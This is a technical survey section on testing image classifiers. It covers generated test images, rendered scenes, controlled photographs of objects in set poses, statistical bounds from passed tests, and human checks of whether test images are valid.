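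Pictures that don't meet the precondition can also produce false passes. If the rule is about a vehicle close ahead and the generator draws an empty road, the rule doesn't apply, but the test still counts as a pass whenever the network doesn't accelerate. To correct for this, the tester can take only the pictures that meet the precondition and divide the number of failures on them by the number of those pictures. Suppose 650 of 1,000 pictures meet the precondition, and 100 tests fail, 90 of them on those 650 pictures. The failure rate is then 90 out of 650, or 13.8%, compared with a raw rate of 10%.

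### Other ways of choosing the pictures

RBT4DNN samples images at random from those that fit a requirement. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) instead searches for failures across a map of named features. *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) systematically covers combinations of latent variables. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) changes existing photographs by editing their captions.

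| Method | How it chooses pictures | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| RBT4DNN | Random pictures that fit a written precondition | An output that breaks the postcondition |
| DeepHyperion | Repeated small changes, keeping the picture closest to failure for each combination of features | A wrong label, or a car that leaves its lane |
| CIT4DNN | Latent codes that cover every combination of three numbers | Two networks that disagree |
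| LANCE | Photographs edited to match a changed caption | A wrong label after the edit |

### DeepHyperion's map of failures

DeepHyperion arranges test pictures on a grid. For handwritten digits, one axis might be boldness and the other rotation, so that one cell is for thin digits leaning left and another for thick digits leaning right. The program stores each digit as a set of curves. At each step it picks a filled cell at random, slightly moves the control points of that digit's curves, and measures the boldness and rotation of the result to find its new cell. It then compares the classifier's confidence in the correct label with its confidence in the most likely wrong label. The new digit replaces the one already in the cell if it is closer to being misclassified, or is misclassified by a wider margin.

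Zohdinasab and colleagues chose the features by having people rate 630 digits and then looking for formulas that agreed with the ratings. The best formula for discontinuity, meaning gaps in the stroke, had a correlation of 0.90 with the ratings. The best formulas for boldness and rotation reached 0.67 and 0.43. The researchers dropped smoothness because its best formula reached only 0.05 and the raters often disagreed with each other about it.

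DeepHyperion searched for failures in a classifier with 99.8% accuracy on real digits, starting from 900 handwritten fives. In an hour, it found failures in more than 100 cells for every pair of features. With rotation and boldness as the axes, it found 7,292 failures on average. DLFuzz, which changes pixels, found 111, and DeepJanus, which looks for pairs of similar inputs that the network treats differently, found 43. In a driving simulator, where the features described the road or the car's behaviour, DeepHyperion found between 140 and 213 failures in ten hours, and DeepJanus found about five.

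None of these counts is a failure rate, because the search keeps whatever brings the classifier closer to a mistake. A classifier that almost never fails on ordinary handwriting could still produce 7,292 failures. The map is more useful for showing where the failures are. Zohdinasab and colleagues mark a cell as dangerous if more than 80% of the pictures generated for it fail and the lower end of a confidence interval for that share is above 65%. The second condition excludes cells with very few pictures. With a 95% interval, even a cell in which every picture failed would need at least eight pictures to qualify.

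A map for the eyeglasses classifier could have head angle and brightness as its axes, and would show failures caused by the two factors together, which testing each factor separately would miss. But DeepHyperion needs a model of the input that a program can change and redraw, such as the curves of a digit. For a face, this would have to be a generator or a three-dimensional model.

### Covering combinations of latent numbers

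CIT4DNN takes its features from a *variational autoencoder*, an encoder and generator trained together so that the codes of the training pictures follow a bell curve in every direction. The method divides the possible values of each number in the code into equally likely ranges, usually 20. The code for a picture of a digit has nine numbers, so there are 20⁹, or 512 billion, combinations of ranges. That is too many to test, so Dola and colleagues cover every combination of ranges for every set of three numbers.

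There are 84 ways to choose three numbers out of nine, and 8,000 combinations of ranges for each choice, so at most 672,000 combinations need covering. Each code covers 84 of them, one for each choice of three numbers. Dola and colleagues needed only 14,658 pictures to cover every feasible combination within the central 99% of the latent space. This method, called *combinatorial interaction testing*, is common for ordinary software. As *TestifAI* (2026) points out, it assumes that most failures need only a few factors to coincide.

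The method can also target rare pictures, whose codes lie unusually far from or close to the centre of the latent space. The share of pictures that revealed a fault rose from 5.2% in the central region to 19.6% in a region that contains about one in 10,000 random codes. For pictures of clothing, the share rose only from 24.4% to 27.0%.

CIT4DNN counts a fault when two networks trained for the same task give different answers. The tester doesn't need to know the right label, but the method misses any mistake that both networks make. If two eyeglasses classifiers both miss thin frames at 28 degrees, CIT4DNN reports no fault. An ambiguous picture can also make two good networks disagree, and CIT4DNN would count that as a fault.

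The digit results suggest that many of the faults come from ambiguous or badly drawn pictures. The two digit classifiers had error rates of 0.95% and 1.47% on real digits, so they could disagree on at most 2.4% of those, but they disagreed on 5.2% of the generated digits even in the central region. Dola and colleagues found that their tests from the central region looked as realistic as other pictures from the same generator. Nobody measured whether the rarest pictures, which produced most of the digit faults, still looked like digits. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that it is often difficult to keep the pictures meaningful with methods of this kind.

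CIT4DNN covered more of the map of digit features than a later version of DeepHyperion did, and it ran in less than two minutes instead of an hour. However, its latent variables aren't labeled with features, so it can guarantee that every combination of three latent values occurs, but not that any picture shows glasses, a hat and a head at 28 degrees. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) objects that rare inputs are not necessarily the ones a particular network handles badly. Mozumder and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that the tests for a written requirement would also cover the latent space systematically.

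### Editing photographs through their captions

LANCE starts from a real photograph with a known label. One model writes a caption, and a language model changes one aspect of it: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the medium (for example, from a photo to a painting). A filter removes edits that would change the label. A diffusion model then redraws the photograph to fit the new caption while keeping everything else the same. In one example, the caption of a dog sled photo changes from huskies to schnauzers, and the classifier no longer recognises the sled.

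Prabhu and colleagues made 781 edited pictures in 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely on the surroundings. As a control, they also redrew the photographs without edits. Accuracy on the redrawn photographs was within 0.4 percentage points of that on the originals, so redrawing did not cause the failures on the edited pictures. Changing the background had the largest effect.

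The control cannot detect edits that remove the object. Prabhu and colleagues asked 15 people about 50 of the pictures, and the original label was still plausible for 95% of them. One bad edit turned a typewriter labelled "space bar" into a stapler. If 5% of the pictures no longer match their label, a classifier will lose about 5% of its correct answers even if it makes no new errors. The last column below gives this loss in percentage points.

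| Classifier | Original photographs | Edited photographs | Drop | Drop that lost labels could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 74.0% | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 79.0% | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| ConvNext | 85.4% | 81.2% | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 48.3% | 8.0 | 2.8 |

Prabhu and colleagues write that bad edits can distort the results but are too rare to matter much. That seems right for CLIP, but lost labels could account for ConvNext's entire drop. Fifty pictures are too few to estimate the 5% precisely, so the real effect could be smaller or larger.

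Edits also change attributes that the tester did not ask to change. When a caption changed from "woman" to "lifeguard", the diffusion model made the person muscular and altered their apparent gender. Changing "people" to "athletes" altered their apparent race. Latent directions have the same entanglement problem. If a classifier fails after a tester edits a photograph of a woman in glasses so that she looks left, the cause may be the angle or something else that changed with it.

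### Newer editors and vision-language models

Recent work checks for such side effects automatically. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) edits photographs with image editors, including FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, to test whether vision-language models explain their answers truthfully. A detector marks the region that the edit should affect, such as the seagulls that are to become pigeons. The method then aligns the original and edited pictures and measures how much of the change falls inside that region. This works for an object with a clear outline, but it is less helpful for a change of lighting, which should affect the whole picture, or for a turned head, where the glasses lie inside the region that has to change.

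Better editors still struggle with unusual content. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) needed pictures that contradict what models learned in training, such as animals with the wrong number of legs, and rejected many of the generated images. This is consistent with the suspicion that generators tend to produce familiar things, although some images were rejected for poor quality or ambiguity. Written requirements often concern rare combinations, so a test suite may be least reliable for the cases the tester most needs to check. The study also passed its ordinary pictures through the same image model, much as Prabhu and colleagues did with their redrawn photographs, so that a difference in drawing style could not explain the results.

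*SeFaR* (2026) stays closer to classifiers and uses a diffusion model to vary pictures by concepts that a person can name. Testers of vision-language models must choose a question as well as a picture, and *VLTest* (2026) looks for failures that involve both. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) applies search, DeepHyperion's basic idea, to models that interpret scenes inside a car.

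### What a clean pass shows

If a network passes all 1,000 tests for a requirement, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate *q* is below about 0.3%, because (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰ falls to 5% at about that rate. The same reasoning applied to the 299 random tests in the background section. For the two driving requirements with no failures in ten rounds of 1,000 tests, the limit is about 0.03%.

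The limit applies to the images this generator produces from this prompt, not to what a camera records. If the generator never produces thin metal frames, a million passed tests provide no evidence about how the model handles them. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) makes the related point that tests following the distribution of the training data find more meaningful faults but cannot guarantee safety with certainty.

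Also, only pictures that satisfy the precondition should count as tests. The lowest match rate in driving is 65%, so at that rate 1,000 pictures contain about 650 valid tests, and the limit rises to 0.46%.

The calculation also requires independent tests, which RBT4DNN provides by starting each picture from fresh random noise. DeepHyperion's tests are not independent because every digit is a modified copy of an earlier one, and neither are several LANCE edits of the same photograph. CIT4DNN's tests are not independent either, because it deliberately spreads out its codes. A clean result from any of the last three methods may still be reassuring, perhaps more so than one from random pictures, but the 0.3% figure does not apply to it.

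For the eyeglasses classifier, a single requirement for all angles below 30 degrees would leave the widest angles poorly tested. If the generated heads were spread like those in FFHQ, only about 70 of 1,000 pictures would show a head turned by 25 to 30 degrees. Even if the classifier made no errors on those 70, it could still misclassify up to 4% of such faces. The tester can lower that limit to 0.3% by writing a separate requirement for 25 to 30 degrees and generating 1,000 pictures for it, provided the classifier again makes no errors.

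## Experiments with rendered scenes and controlled photographs

A tester who renders a three-dimensional model of a head, or photographs a real person in a rotating chair, sets the head's angle instead of measuring it afterwards. The tester can also set the position and brightness of a lamp. The tester can then test the eyeglasses specification as written, in degrees, without a learned generator.

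A renderer draws a picture from a description of each object's shape (a mesh of small triangles), the image that covers its surface, the lamps, the background and the camera. Changing the number for head angle changes nothing else in the description, so turning a rendered head doesn't add or remove glasses. *PUG* (2023), a family of datasets from researchers at Meta and the Mila institute in Quebec, uses the video-game software Unreal Engine, which took about a second per picture on one graphics card. At that speed, rendering one head at every whole degree from −30 to 30 would take about a minute. Getting good models of many different heads is harder.

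Proofs over camera motion use similar scene models, but the experiments below only sample pictures, so they work with a classifier of any size.

### Objects in random poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested Inception-v3, a classifier with 77.45% accuracy on ImageNet photographs. They rendered 3D models of 30 vehicles and street objects, each from a different ImageNet class. They placed each object at a random position and distance and rotated it by random angles in *yaw* (like a head turning sideways), *pitch* (nodding) and *roll* (tilting towards a shoulder). For the median object, the classifier labelled only 3.09% of the pictures correctly.

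These poses include upside-down buses and buses so far away that they cover few pixels. To check their 3D models, Alcorn and colleagues also rendered each object upright, from 12 angles around a full circle and at three distances. The classifier labeled 83.23% of those pictures correctly, far more than for the random poses. So most of the failures in the random poses must come from pitch, roll, distance and position, not from yaw, which is the only angle in the eyeglasses specification. The 83.23% is probably a little high, because the researchers used this check to choose the best 30 of about 100 3D models.

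They also took 100 random poses of each object that the classifier had got right, and changed one pose parameter at a time. The median smallest change that caused a mistake was 10.31 degrees in yaw, 8.02 in pitch and 9.17 in roll, and many poses failed after smaller changes. But the starting poses were often odd ones that the classifier happened to get right, so the figures don't mean that a 10-degree turn would make it misclassify a bus seen from the front.

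In the paper, AlexNet, an older network, also misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 confidently got wrong. This overlap is hardly evidence that the two networks share particular weaknesses, because AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses of these objects.

### Searching for the worst viewpoint

Random poses measure average performance, but a specification that covers every angle in a range depends on performance at the worst one. In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) searched for such worst-case viewpoints. They trained a neural radiance field, the kind of learned scene model described earlier, for each of 100 synthetic objects. They described the camera with three angles and three position coordinates. It could circle the object fully and pitch up to 30 degrees either way, with wide limits on roll and narrow limits on position. They chose these limits to keep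 the objects recognisable to people.

ViewFool looks for a whole distribution *p* of bad viewpoints instead of a single one. It maximises

E[loss] + λ · H(*p*),

where the loss is high when the classifier is wrong, H(*p*) measures how widely the viewpoints spread, and λ sets how much the spread matters. Without the second term, the search settles on a narrow cluster, with a standard deviation in yaw of 4.6 degrees. With λ = 0.01 the figure is 21.6 degrees. A wide cluster is more useful to a tester because nobody can hold a real camera at exactly the computed angle.

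The program draws 50 viewpoints from the distribution, renders them, moves the distribution towards those with the highest loss, and repeats this 100 times. It needs only the classifier's outputs. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on the 100 objects.

| Viewpoints | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary views | 80.7% | 79.3% |
| Random views within the limits | 46.0% | 52.5% |
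| Worst view found for each object | 2% | 8% |

ResNet-50 classified almost half of the random views correctly, but the search found a view it misclassified for 98 of the 100 objects. The model could therefore satisfy a specification covering the whole range for at most two objects, and a better search might have found failures for those too.

Dong and colleagues then collected 10,000 pictures from these bad viewpoints into a benchmark, ImageNet-V, and ran 40 classifiers on it. Most scored between 70% and 80% on ordinary views of the same objects, but the best score on ImageNet-V, from a large transformer, was 49.85%. The researchers had chosen the viewpoints because they fooled ResNet-50, so the benchmark is harder for that network than for the others, and scores on it don't estimate how often any classifier fails in everyday use.

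### Light, background and combinations

Alcorn and colleagues repeated their random poses in bright, medium and dark scenes. For the typical object, accuracy differed by at most 2.29 percentage points between any two lighting levels. This is weak evidence that lighting doesn't matter, because accuracy can barely fall when a classifier is right only 3% of the time. A fair test of lighting has to start from poses that the classifier handles well.

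*PUG* varied lighting separately from other factors. Its test set for ImageNet classifiers has 88,328 pictures of 724 objects in 151 classes. The pictures vary one factor at a time, across 18 camera orientations, 18 object orientations, seven light intensities, and a range of sizes, textures and backgrounds. The table shows four of the 11 models tested. DINOv2 learned its features from unlabeled pictures.

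| Model | ImageNet photographs | Camera yaw | Object yaw | Object roll | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 38.1% | 38.0% | 22.9% | 13.6% |
| Swin | 83.6% | 56.0% | 56.9% | 34.2% | 19.1% |
| DINOv2 | 84.5% | 45.6% | 47.5% | 28.5% | 6.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 52.3% | 51.8% | 26.4% | 4.3% |

For yaw, moving the camera around the object and turning the object in front of the camera gave accuracies within two points of each other for all 11 models. If that also holds for faces, a tester could keep the person still and move the camera, which is easier to do precisely.

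The drop in accuracy from the first column to the others combines the effect of angle or light with the effect of using rendered pictures. The right baseline for isolating angle or light is accuracy on the same rendered objects in an ordinary pose and ordinary light.

Swin's average accuracy over the seven light intensities is 19.1%, which it would get if it classified every picture correctly at one intensity, about a third at another, and none at the other five. Lighting figures this low could mean that the classifiers really are that sensitive, or that several of the intensities leave the object nearly black or washed out. Finding out would require plotting accuracy against intensity and asking people what they can see in each picture.

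Varying one factor at a time keeps the test set small, at 122 pictures per object. Rendering every combination would produce about 9 million pictures per object and take roughly 200 years on a single graphics card. *PUG* includes a simpler set of 215,040 pictures that covers every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera orientations.

Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, built a tool that renders combinations of changes chosen by the tester, such as rotation, zoom, background or time of day. They used it to test a ResNet-18 on 3D models of objects from 16 ImageNet classes. The network was generally very good at recognising an orange at double zoom, but failed at that zoom against one sunny mountain background. Tests that varied zoom and background separately would miss this kind of failure.

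Leclerc and colleagues used the same tool to find out why the network did worse on a coffee mug when the inside of the mug was visible. They suspected that the network relied on seeing coffee, since mugs in ImageNet usually contain some, so they rendered the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The network gave the same answer for all the mixtures at only 20.7% of viewpoints. A tester could examine an eyeglasses classifier in the same way by changing the reflections in the lenses while keeping the head at 28 degrees.

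### How well renderings predict photographs

A rendered object can be easier or harder to classify than a photographed one even before a tester changes the viewpoint. Leclerc and colleagues rendered objects in simple poses on a white background and compared the results with ImageNet photographs of the same classes. ResNet-18 correctly classified 100% of the rendered baseballs and 66% of the photographed ones, but only 17.5% of the rendered bowls and 84% of the photographed ones. If a tester rotated the bowl and accuracy was low, the angle would not be the cause of most of the failures.

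Alcorn and colleagues made 116 pairs of photographs and matching renderings, and judged that most of the renderings would pass for real if seen alone. This suggests that the 3D models are realistic, but a classifier may react to details that a person overlooks.

A more direct check is to rebuild rendered scenes in a real room. Leclerc and colleagues had three-dimensional models of a studio and several household objects. For each object, they picked five renderings that ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five it had misclassified. They placed the real object in the same position, lined up the camera with a phone app, and photographed it. In 85% of cases, the network was either right about both the rendering and the photograph or wrong about both. If its results on the renderings had been unrelated to its results on the photographs, the figure would have been about 50%, because half of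 the chosen renderings were failures.

Agreement of 85% is good enough for finding weaknesses but not for certifying high accuracy. If the rate is the same for renderings classified correctly and incorrectly, a classifier that was right about every rendering would be right about only 85% of the matching photographs, well short of a 95% requirement. Some of the disagreement must come from imperfect placement of the objects, so the renderings may be better than this. Agreement was lower for metallic objects such as the hammer and the drill, possibly because reflective surfaces are hard to model.

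Dong and colleagues measured a different gap. Their radiance fields are learned approximations of the synthetic objects, so they could draw each bad viewpoint again from the original model. With rotation and translation combined, ResNet-50 failed on 98% of the approximated views and 91% of the original ones. When the camera could only shift and not rotate, the figures were 67% and 46%. In that case, close to a third of the apparent failures came from the approximation. (The paper calls the originals "real" images, but they are also renderings.)

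They then filmed eight real objects from close to the viewpoints predicted to cause errors. ResNet-50 misclassified 81% to 100% of the video frames for seven of them, including a keyboard, a shoe and a pineapple. It made no errors on the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from every side. Alcorn and colleagues had also found ball-shaped objects much easier to classify. The experiment shows that predicted failures are usually real. A tester who wants to approve a classifier also needs to know whether predicted successes are real, and only the *3DB* experiment checked both.

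### Photographs of posed objects

Controlled photographs avoid the gap between rendered and real images. For *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019), workers recruited online photographed household objects in their own homes. An app showed each worker which of four rooms to use, which of 50 rotations to put the object in, and whether to photograph it from above, from the side or at 45 degrees. The researchers chose these settings at random, which broke the usual link between an object and its surroundings. They collected 95,824 photographs, checked each one by hand, and kept 50,000, covering 313 kinds of object.

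Six classifiers published between 2012 and 2018 were tested on the 113 kinds of object in ObjectNet that also occur in ImageNet. They performed 40 to 45% worse than on ImageNet. Newer classifiers did better on both collections, but the gap remained large.

TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019) quotes the researchers as finding gaps of 15% for background, 20% for rotation and 15% for viewpoint. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the work, pointed out that accuracy recovered under favourable conditions. This suggests that home lighting and cheap phone cameras did not cause most of the drop, since the favourable photographs had them too. The recovery doesn't show how a classifier reacts to a change of lighting, because nobody controlled the lighting.

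*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) argues that the classifiers had learned from pictures of single objects, while *ObjectNet* shows them whole scenes, so the drop in accuracy could come from having to find the object rather than from its pose. Barbu and colleagues write that most of their objects are near the centre of the picture and rarely hidden, which answers part of the objection. Cropping each photograph to the object could test the rest, and the 2021 paper adds boxes around the objects in 18,574 photographs for that purpose.

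*ObjectNet* is too coarse to test a specification stated in degrees. Workers placed objects only to within about 20 degrees of the requested rotation, so a request for 10 degrees could produce 30. Each kind of object also has 600 combinations of room, rotation and viewpoint but only about 160 photographs, and different workers photographed different objects. The collection can therefore give an average over many objects, but it can't show the angle at which the classifier stops recognizing a particular chair. It also doesn't include faces, because Barbu and colleagues left out people for privacy reasons.

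*OOWL500* (2021) argues for bringing data collection "back to the lab", where researchers can control pose, distance and the direction of the light. It uses drones to photograph objects from a fixed set of views. For the eyeglasses classifier, a ring of fixed cameras around a chair could replace the drones and photograph every angle at once, so the person's expression could not change between pictures.

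### Training on unusual views, and newer models

In 2018, Alcorn and colleagues tried to correct AlexNet's errors by adding misclassified poses of their 30 objects to its training data. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same classes it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had mostly learned about those 30 objects, so an auditor who tested it only on them would have missed its poor performance on others.

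In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), Ruan, Dong and colleagues alternated between searching for bad viewpoints and training on them, looking for several clusters of bad viewpoints per object instead of one. They report significantly better robustness for various classifiers, and add a method that computes a certified range of viewpoints. Their larger benchmark, ImageNet-V+, replaces the 100-object version. A companion paper, *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), notes that photograph collections such as *ObjectNet* cannot measure performance at the worst viewpoint, so a classifier could improve on one kind of test and not the other.

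These classifiers are all old now, but viewpoint still causes trouble for newer ones. The CLIP variant that classified 12% of objects correctly from their worst viewpoints is from a 2025 study. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested whether vision-language models can judge how far a task has progressed by comparing a picture with a demonstration. Most models did substantially worse when the picture and the demonstration came from different camera views, and performance dropped most for small and medium-sized models. Asking the models to reason first gave weak models little benefit. It helped strong ones such as GPT-5 modestly when the views differed, but often made their answers worse when the view stayed the same. Judging progress is harder than naming an object, so these results don't show how often such a model would miss a pair of glasses, and models released since may do better.

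The way these models learn may partly explain this. *PoseBench* (2026) observes that almost no method for training general-purpose vision models teaches them about pose, and that many encourage them to ignore it. Its test gives a model a picture of an object and checks whether the pictures the model finds most similar show the object in a similar pose. Ignoring pose would help an eyeglasses classifier, but the extractor that measures head angle for a specification needs to be sensitive to it, so one general-purpose model may be a poor basis for both.

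Lighting is harder to judge from current benchmarks. According to *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), most robustness tests for vision-language models use corrupted images or adversarial changes. Darkening a finished photograph changes all the pixels by a formula, whereas moving a lamp to one side of a face also moves the shadow of the nose and may put a bright reflection on one lens of the person's glasses. A model that handles the darkened photograph may fail when the lamp moves.

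### From a curve of accuracy to a specification

Once the tester knows the true angle of every picture, they can plot accuracy against angle. The specification can then be the largest range of angles over which accuracy stays above 95%. As with the earlier 95% criterion, this range depends on what the tester counts.

Suppose a tester photographs 100 people in glasses every five degrees as they turn to one side, and the classifier makes the mistakes in this invented table. Suppose also, as an extreme case, that it never misclassifies the same person twice.

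| Angle | Correct at this angle | Average over all angles so far | People with no mistakes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5° | 99% | 99.5% | 99% |
| 10° | 99% | 99.3% | 98% |
| 15° | 98% | 99.0% | 96% |
| 20° | 98% | 98.8% | 94% |
| 25° | 97% | 98.5% | 91% |
| 30° | 96% | 98.1% | 87% |
| 35° | 93% | 97.5% | 80% |
| 40° | 84% | 96.0% | 64% |
| 45° | 70% | 93.4% | 34% |

If the tester averages accuracy over the whole range, the classifier passes up to 40 degrees, although it is wrong about 16 of the 100 people at that angle. If accuracy has to exceed 95% at each angle, the limit is 30 degrees. If the classifier must make no mistakes anywhere in the range for more than 95% of people, the limit is 15 degrees. If it must be right about every person, it fails at 5 degrees and passes only on the frontal view.

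The gap between the 30-degree and 15-degree limits depends on which people the mistakes affect. If the same four people, perhaps those with the thinnest frames, accounted for every mistake up to 30 degrees, the other 96% would have no mistakes in that range and both limits would be 30 degrees. Real classifiers will usually fall in between. A curve of averages can't show where, so the tester has to keep each person's results.

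The 30-degree limit is also less certain than it looks in the table. With 100 people, a classifier whose true accuracy is exactly 95% will make four or fewer mistakes more than 40% of the time. To claim with 95% confidence that accuracy at an angle is above 95%, the tester can accept at most one mistake in 100, which lowers the limit to 10 degrees. If the classifier kept misclassifying about 4% of people at 30 degrees, the tester would need about 1,400 people to establish that its accuracy there was above 95%. Rendering the same 100 heads at more angles would make the curve smoother, but the tester would still need about 1,300 more people.

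## Human judgements of test images and of reasonable ranges

A curve of accuracy against head angle is useful only if the test images are valid, and it doesn't show how wide the range of angles should be. If a generated image has lost a woman's glasses, a classifier that answers "no glasses" is right. If her head has turned so far that nobody could see the glasses, a wrong answer is weak evidence of a flaw in the classifier. Researchers therefore ask people whether test images are valid, and how much an image can change before people make mistakes too.

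A valid test image is realistic, satisfies the precondition and keeps the label that the test assumes. An image can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Riccio and Tonella (2022) point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that a dog in a digitally altered image can look extremely unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal. In RBT4DNN's green-light tests, the failures that the researchers examined looked realistic but did not satisfy the precondition.

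### Crowd workers and chest X-rays

Bharadhwaj and colleagues wanted to know how far they could vary the latent codes of chest X-rays before the generated images stopped looking real, so that AuditAI's spec sheet could exclude wider ranges. They showed paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk pairs of X-rays, one real and one generated. Each pair stayed on the screen for two seconds, although the workers had been told five, and they then chose the more realistic image.

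A worker who cannot tell the difference will be right half the time on average. Over 2,000 evaluations for each range, workers were right close to 50% of the time for ε up to 1.0, and more than 70% of the time for ε of 4.0 and above. If they recognised some fakes with certainty and guessed the rest, 70% correct means they recognised 40% of the fakes. Each worker could judge up to 200 pairs, so as few as ten people could have supplied all the answers for one range.

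In the introduction, Bharadhwaj and colleagues make the stronger claim that people could not distinguish generated images from real ones for variations up to 62% of the nominal value. The nominal ε is 2.0, so 62% would be 1.24. The reported results support near-chance guessing only up to 1.0, which is 50%. The introduction also describes these variations as "pixel-space", so the 62% may come from a conversion that the paper doesn't explain.

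The paper recommends leaving ranges of 4.0 and above out of the spec sheet. This cut-off is lenient, because workers could already spot a large share of the fake images at that point. A cautious auditor would stop at 1.0, which would also exclude the ranges with the worst verified errors.

The workers judged whether an image looked like a real X-ray, not whether it showed pneumonia. All had Mechanical Turk's "Master" status, which reflects reliable work on the site, not medical training. An image that had lost every sign of pneumonia could still look real to them.

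The check with an existing pneumonia classifier, described earlier, comes closer to measuring whether the images still match their intended labels. At ε = 1.0, workers could hardly tell the images from real ones, but the classifier disagreed with the intended label for 16% of them. Radiologists could show how many of these disagreements were the classifier's mistakes by reading the images without knowing the intended labels. Bharadhwaj and colleagues ran the study only on X-rays, so there is no similar evidence about the generated faces in their eyeglasses tests.

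### When a generated image changes its label

Riccio and Tonella asked people to label test images instead of judging how realistic they looked. They ran five test image generators and collected only images that the classifier under test got wrong. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the numbers inside a generative model, and DeepJanus bends the curves that make up a digit. For each image, two crowd workers chose the class it showed or answered that it didn't belong to any. 220 people took part.

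The table gives the results for handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers, with 100 pictures per program, all of which started as a five. "Recognisable" means that both workers saw some digit. The last column of each pair is the share of pictures that show a real mistake by the classifier, calculated by multiplying the two percentages that Riccio and Tonella report.

| Program | Handwritten: recognisable | Handwritten: also still a five | House numbers: recognisable | House numbers: also still a five |
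|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 75% | 77% | 61% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 48% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 8% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 53% | 81% | 37% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 5% |

Sinvad's house-number images are the clearest example of a test counting correct answers as failures. People recognised 90% of the images as digits, but nearly all had turned into a different digit, such as a one, so the classifier was often right to change its answer.

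This happens partly because such programs keep changing a picture until the classifier no longer outputs "five", and turning the five into another digit is an easy way to do that. Changed labels will therefore be more common among the failures than in the generator's output as a whole. The same would happen with eyeglasses, because a search for faces on which the classifier misses the glasses will tend to find faces whose glasses have faded.

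The percentages also leave out pictures on which the two workers disagreed about whether there was a digit, including about a quarter of the house-number pictures. The omitted pictures are probably the most ambiguous, so the true results are likely somewhat worse.

### Automatic validators

Asking people to judge every test image is slow, so researchers have built programs to do it. Riccio and Tonella tested two of them, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder trained on the same pictures as the classifier. If the autoencoder's redrawn version of a test picture differs too much from the original, the program rejects the picture as unlike the training data. DAIV sets the limit by comparing ordinary pictures with a collection of unrelated ones. SelfOracle's limit depends on how many ordinary pictures it is allowed to reject wrongly.

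The validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But a program that approved every picture would have agreed with people 88% of the time, because people found 96% of the handwritten digits, 81% of the house numbers and about 87% of the ImageNet pictures recognisable.

The validators did worse than their average on some sets of images. People could not recognise 18 of DeepXplore's handwritten digits, and both validators approved all 18. Of the 75 that people did recognise, SelfOracle rejected 60 and DAIV rejected 65, mostly because the background was no longer completely black. On ImageNet, both validators approved every picture, including some from Sinvad that people saw as a jumble of unrelated parts. An autoencoder trained on such varied photographs can reproduce almost any texture, whether or not the whole picture makes sense.

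Resemblance to the training data is also the wrong test for many specifications. Heads at 28 degrees are rare in face datasets, so a validator that checks for resemblance could reject the pictures the tester needs. It also cannot detect when altering an image has changed its correct label, because a well-drawn 1 resembles the training data as much as a well-drawn 5 does.

A more recent approach, described in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025), combines several measures of how much a picture has changed and learns from human judgements, collecting more of them as it goes. It reached an average accuracy of 97%, at least 12.9% better than two earlier validators given the same amount of manual work. A tester would still need to know what share of the pictures was valid to interpret the 97%.

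### Diffusion models as test generators

Diffusion models produce more convincing photographs than older generators, but their test images are not always more valid. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) compared a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, which is a diffusion model, with GANs and variational autoencoders. For each generator, the same search program changed the latent codes until a classifier made a mistake, and 364 people then labelled the resulting images. The table shows how many of the misclassified images were recognised by both assessors and kept their original label, using the larger of two step sizes.

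| Pictures | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 42 of 96 (44%) | 12 of 87 (14%) |
| House numbers | 15 of 83 (18%) | 4 of 95 (4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 of 69 (7%) | 37 of 87 (43%) |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 23 of 85 (27%) | 46 of 87 (53%) |
| ImageNet pizzas | 44 of 99 (44%) | 63 of 73 (86%) |

The diffusion model did much better than the GAN on photographs of objects and much worse on digits. It was pre-trained mainly on colour pictures, which may explain its poor results on handwritten digits but not on house numbers, which are in colour. Smaller steps improved the results on house numbers, where 15 of 66 failures were then usable. These percentages are not comparable with Riccio and Tonella's, because the total here includes pictures on which the assessors disagreed.

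Even for teddy bears, nearly half of the 87 apparent failures were not usable, so a developer who counted them all would greatly overestimate how many mistakes the search had found.

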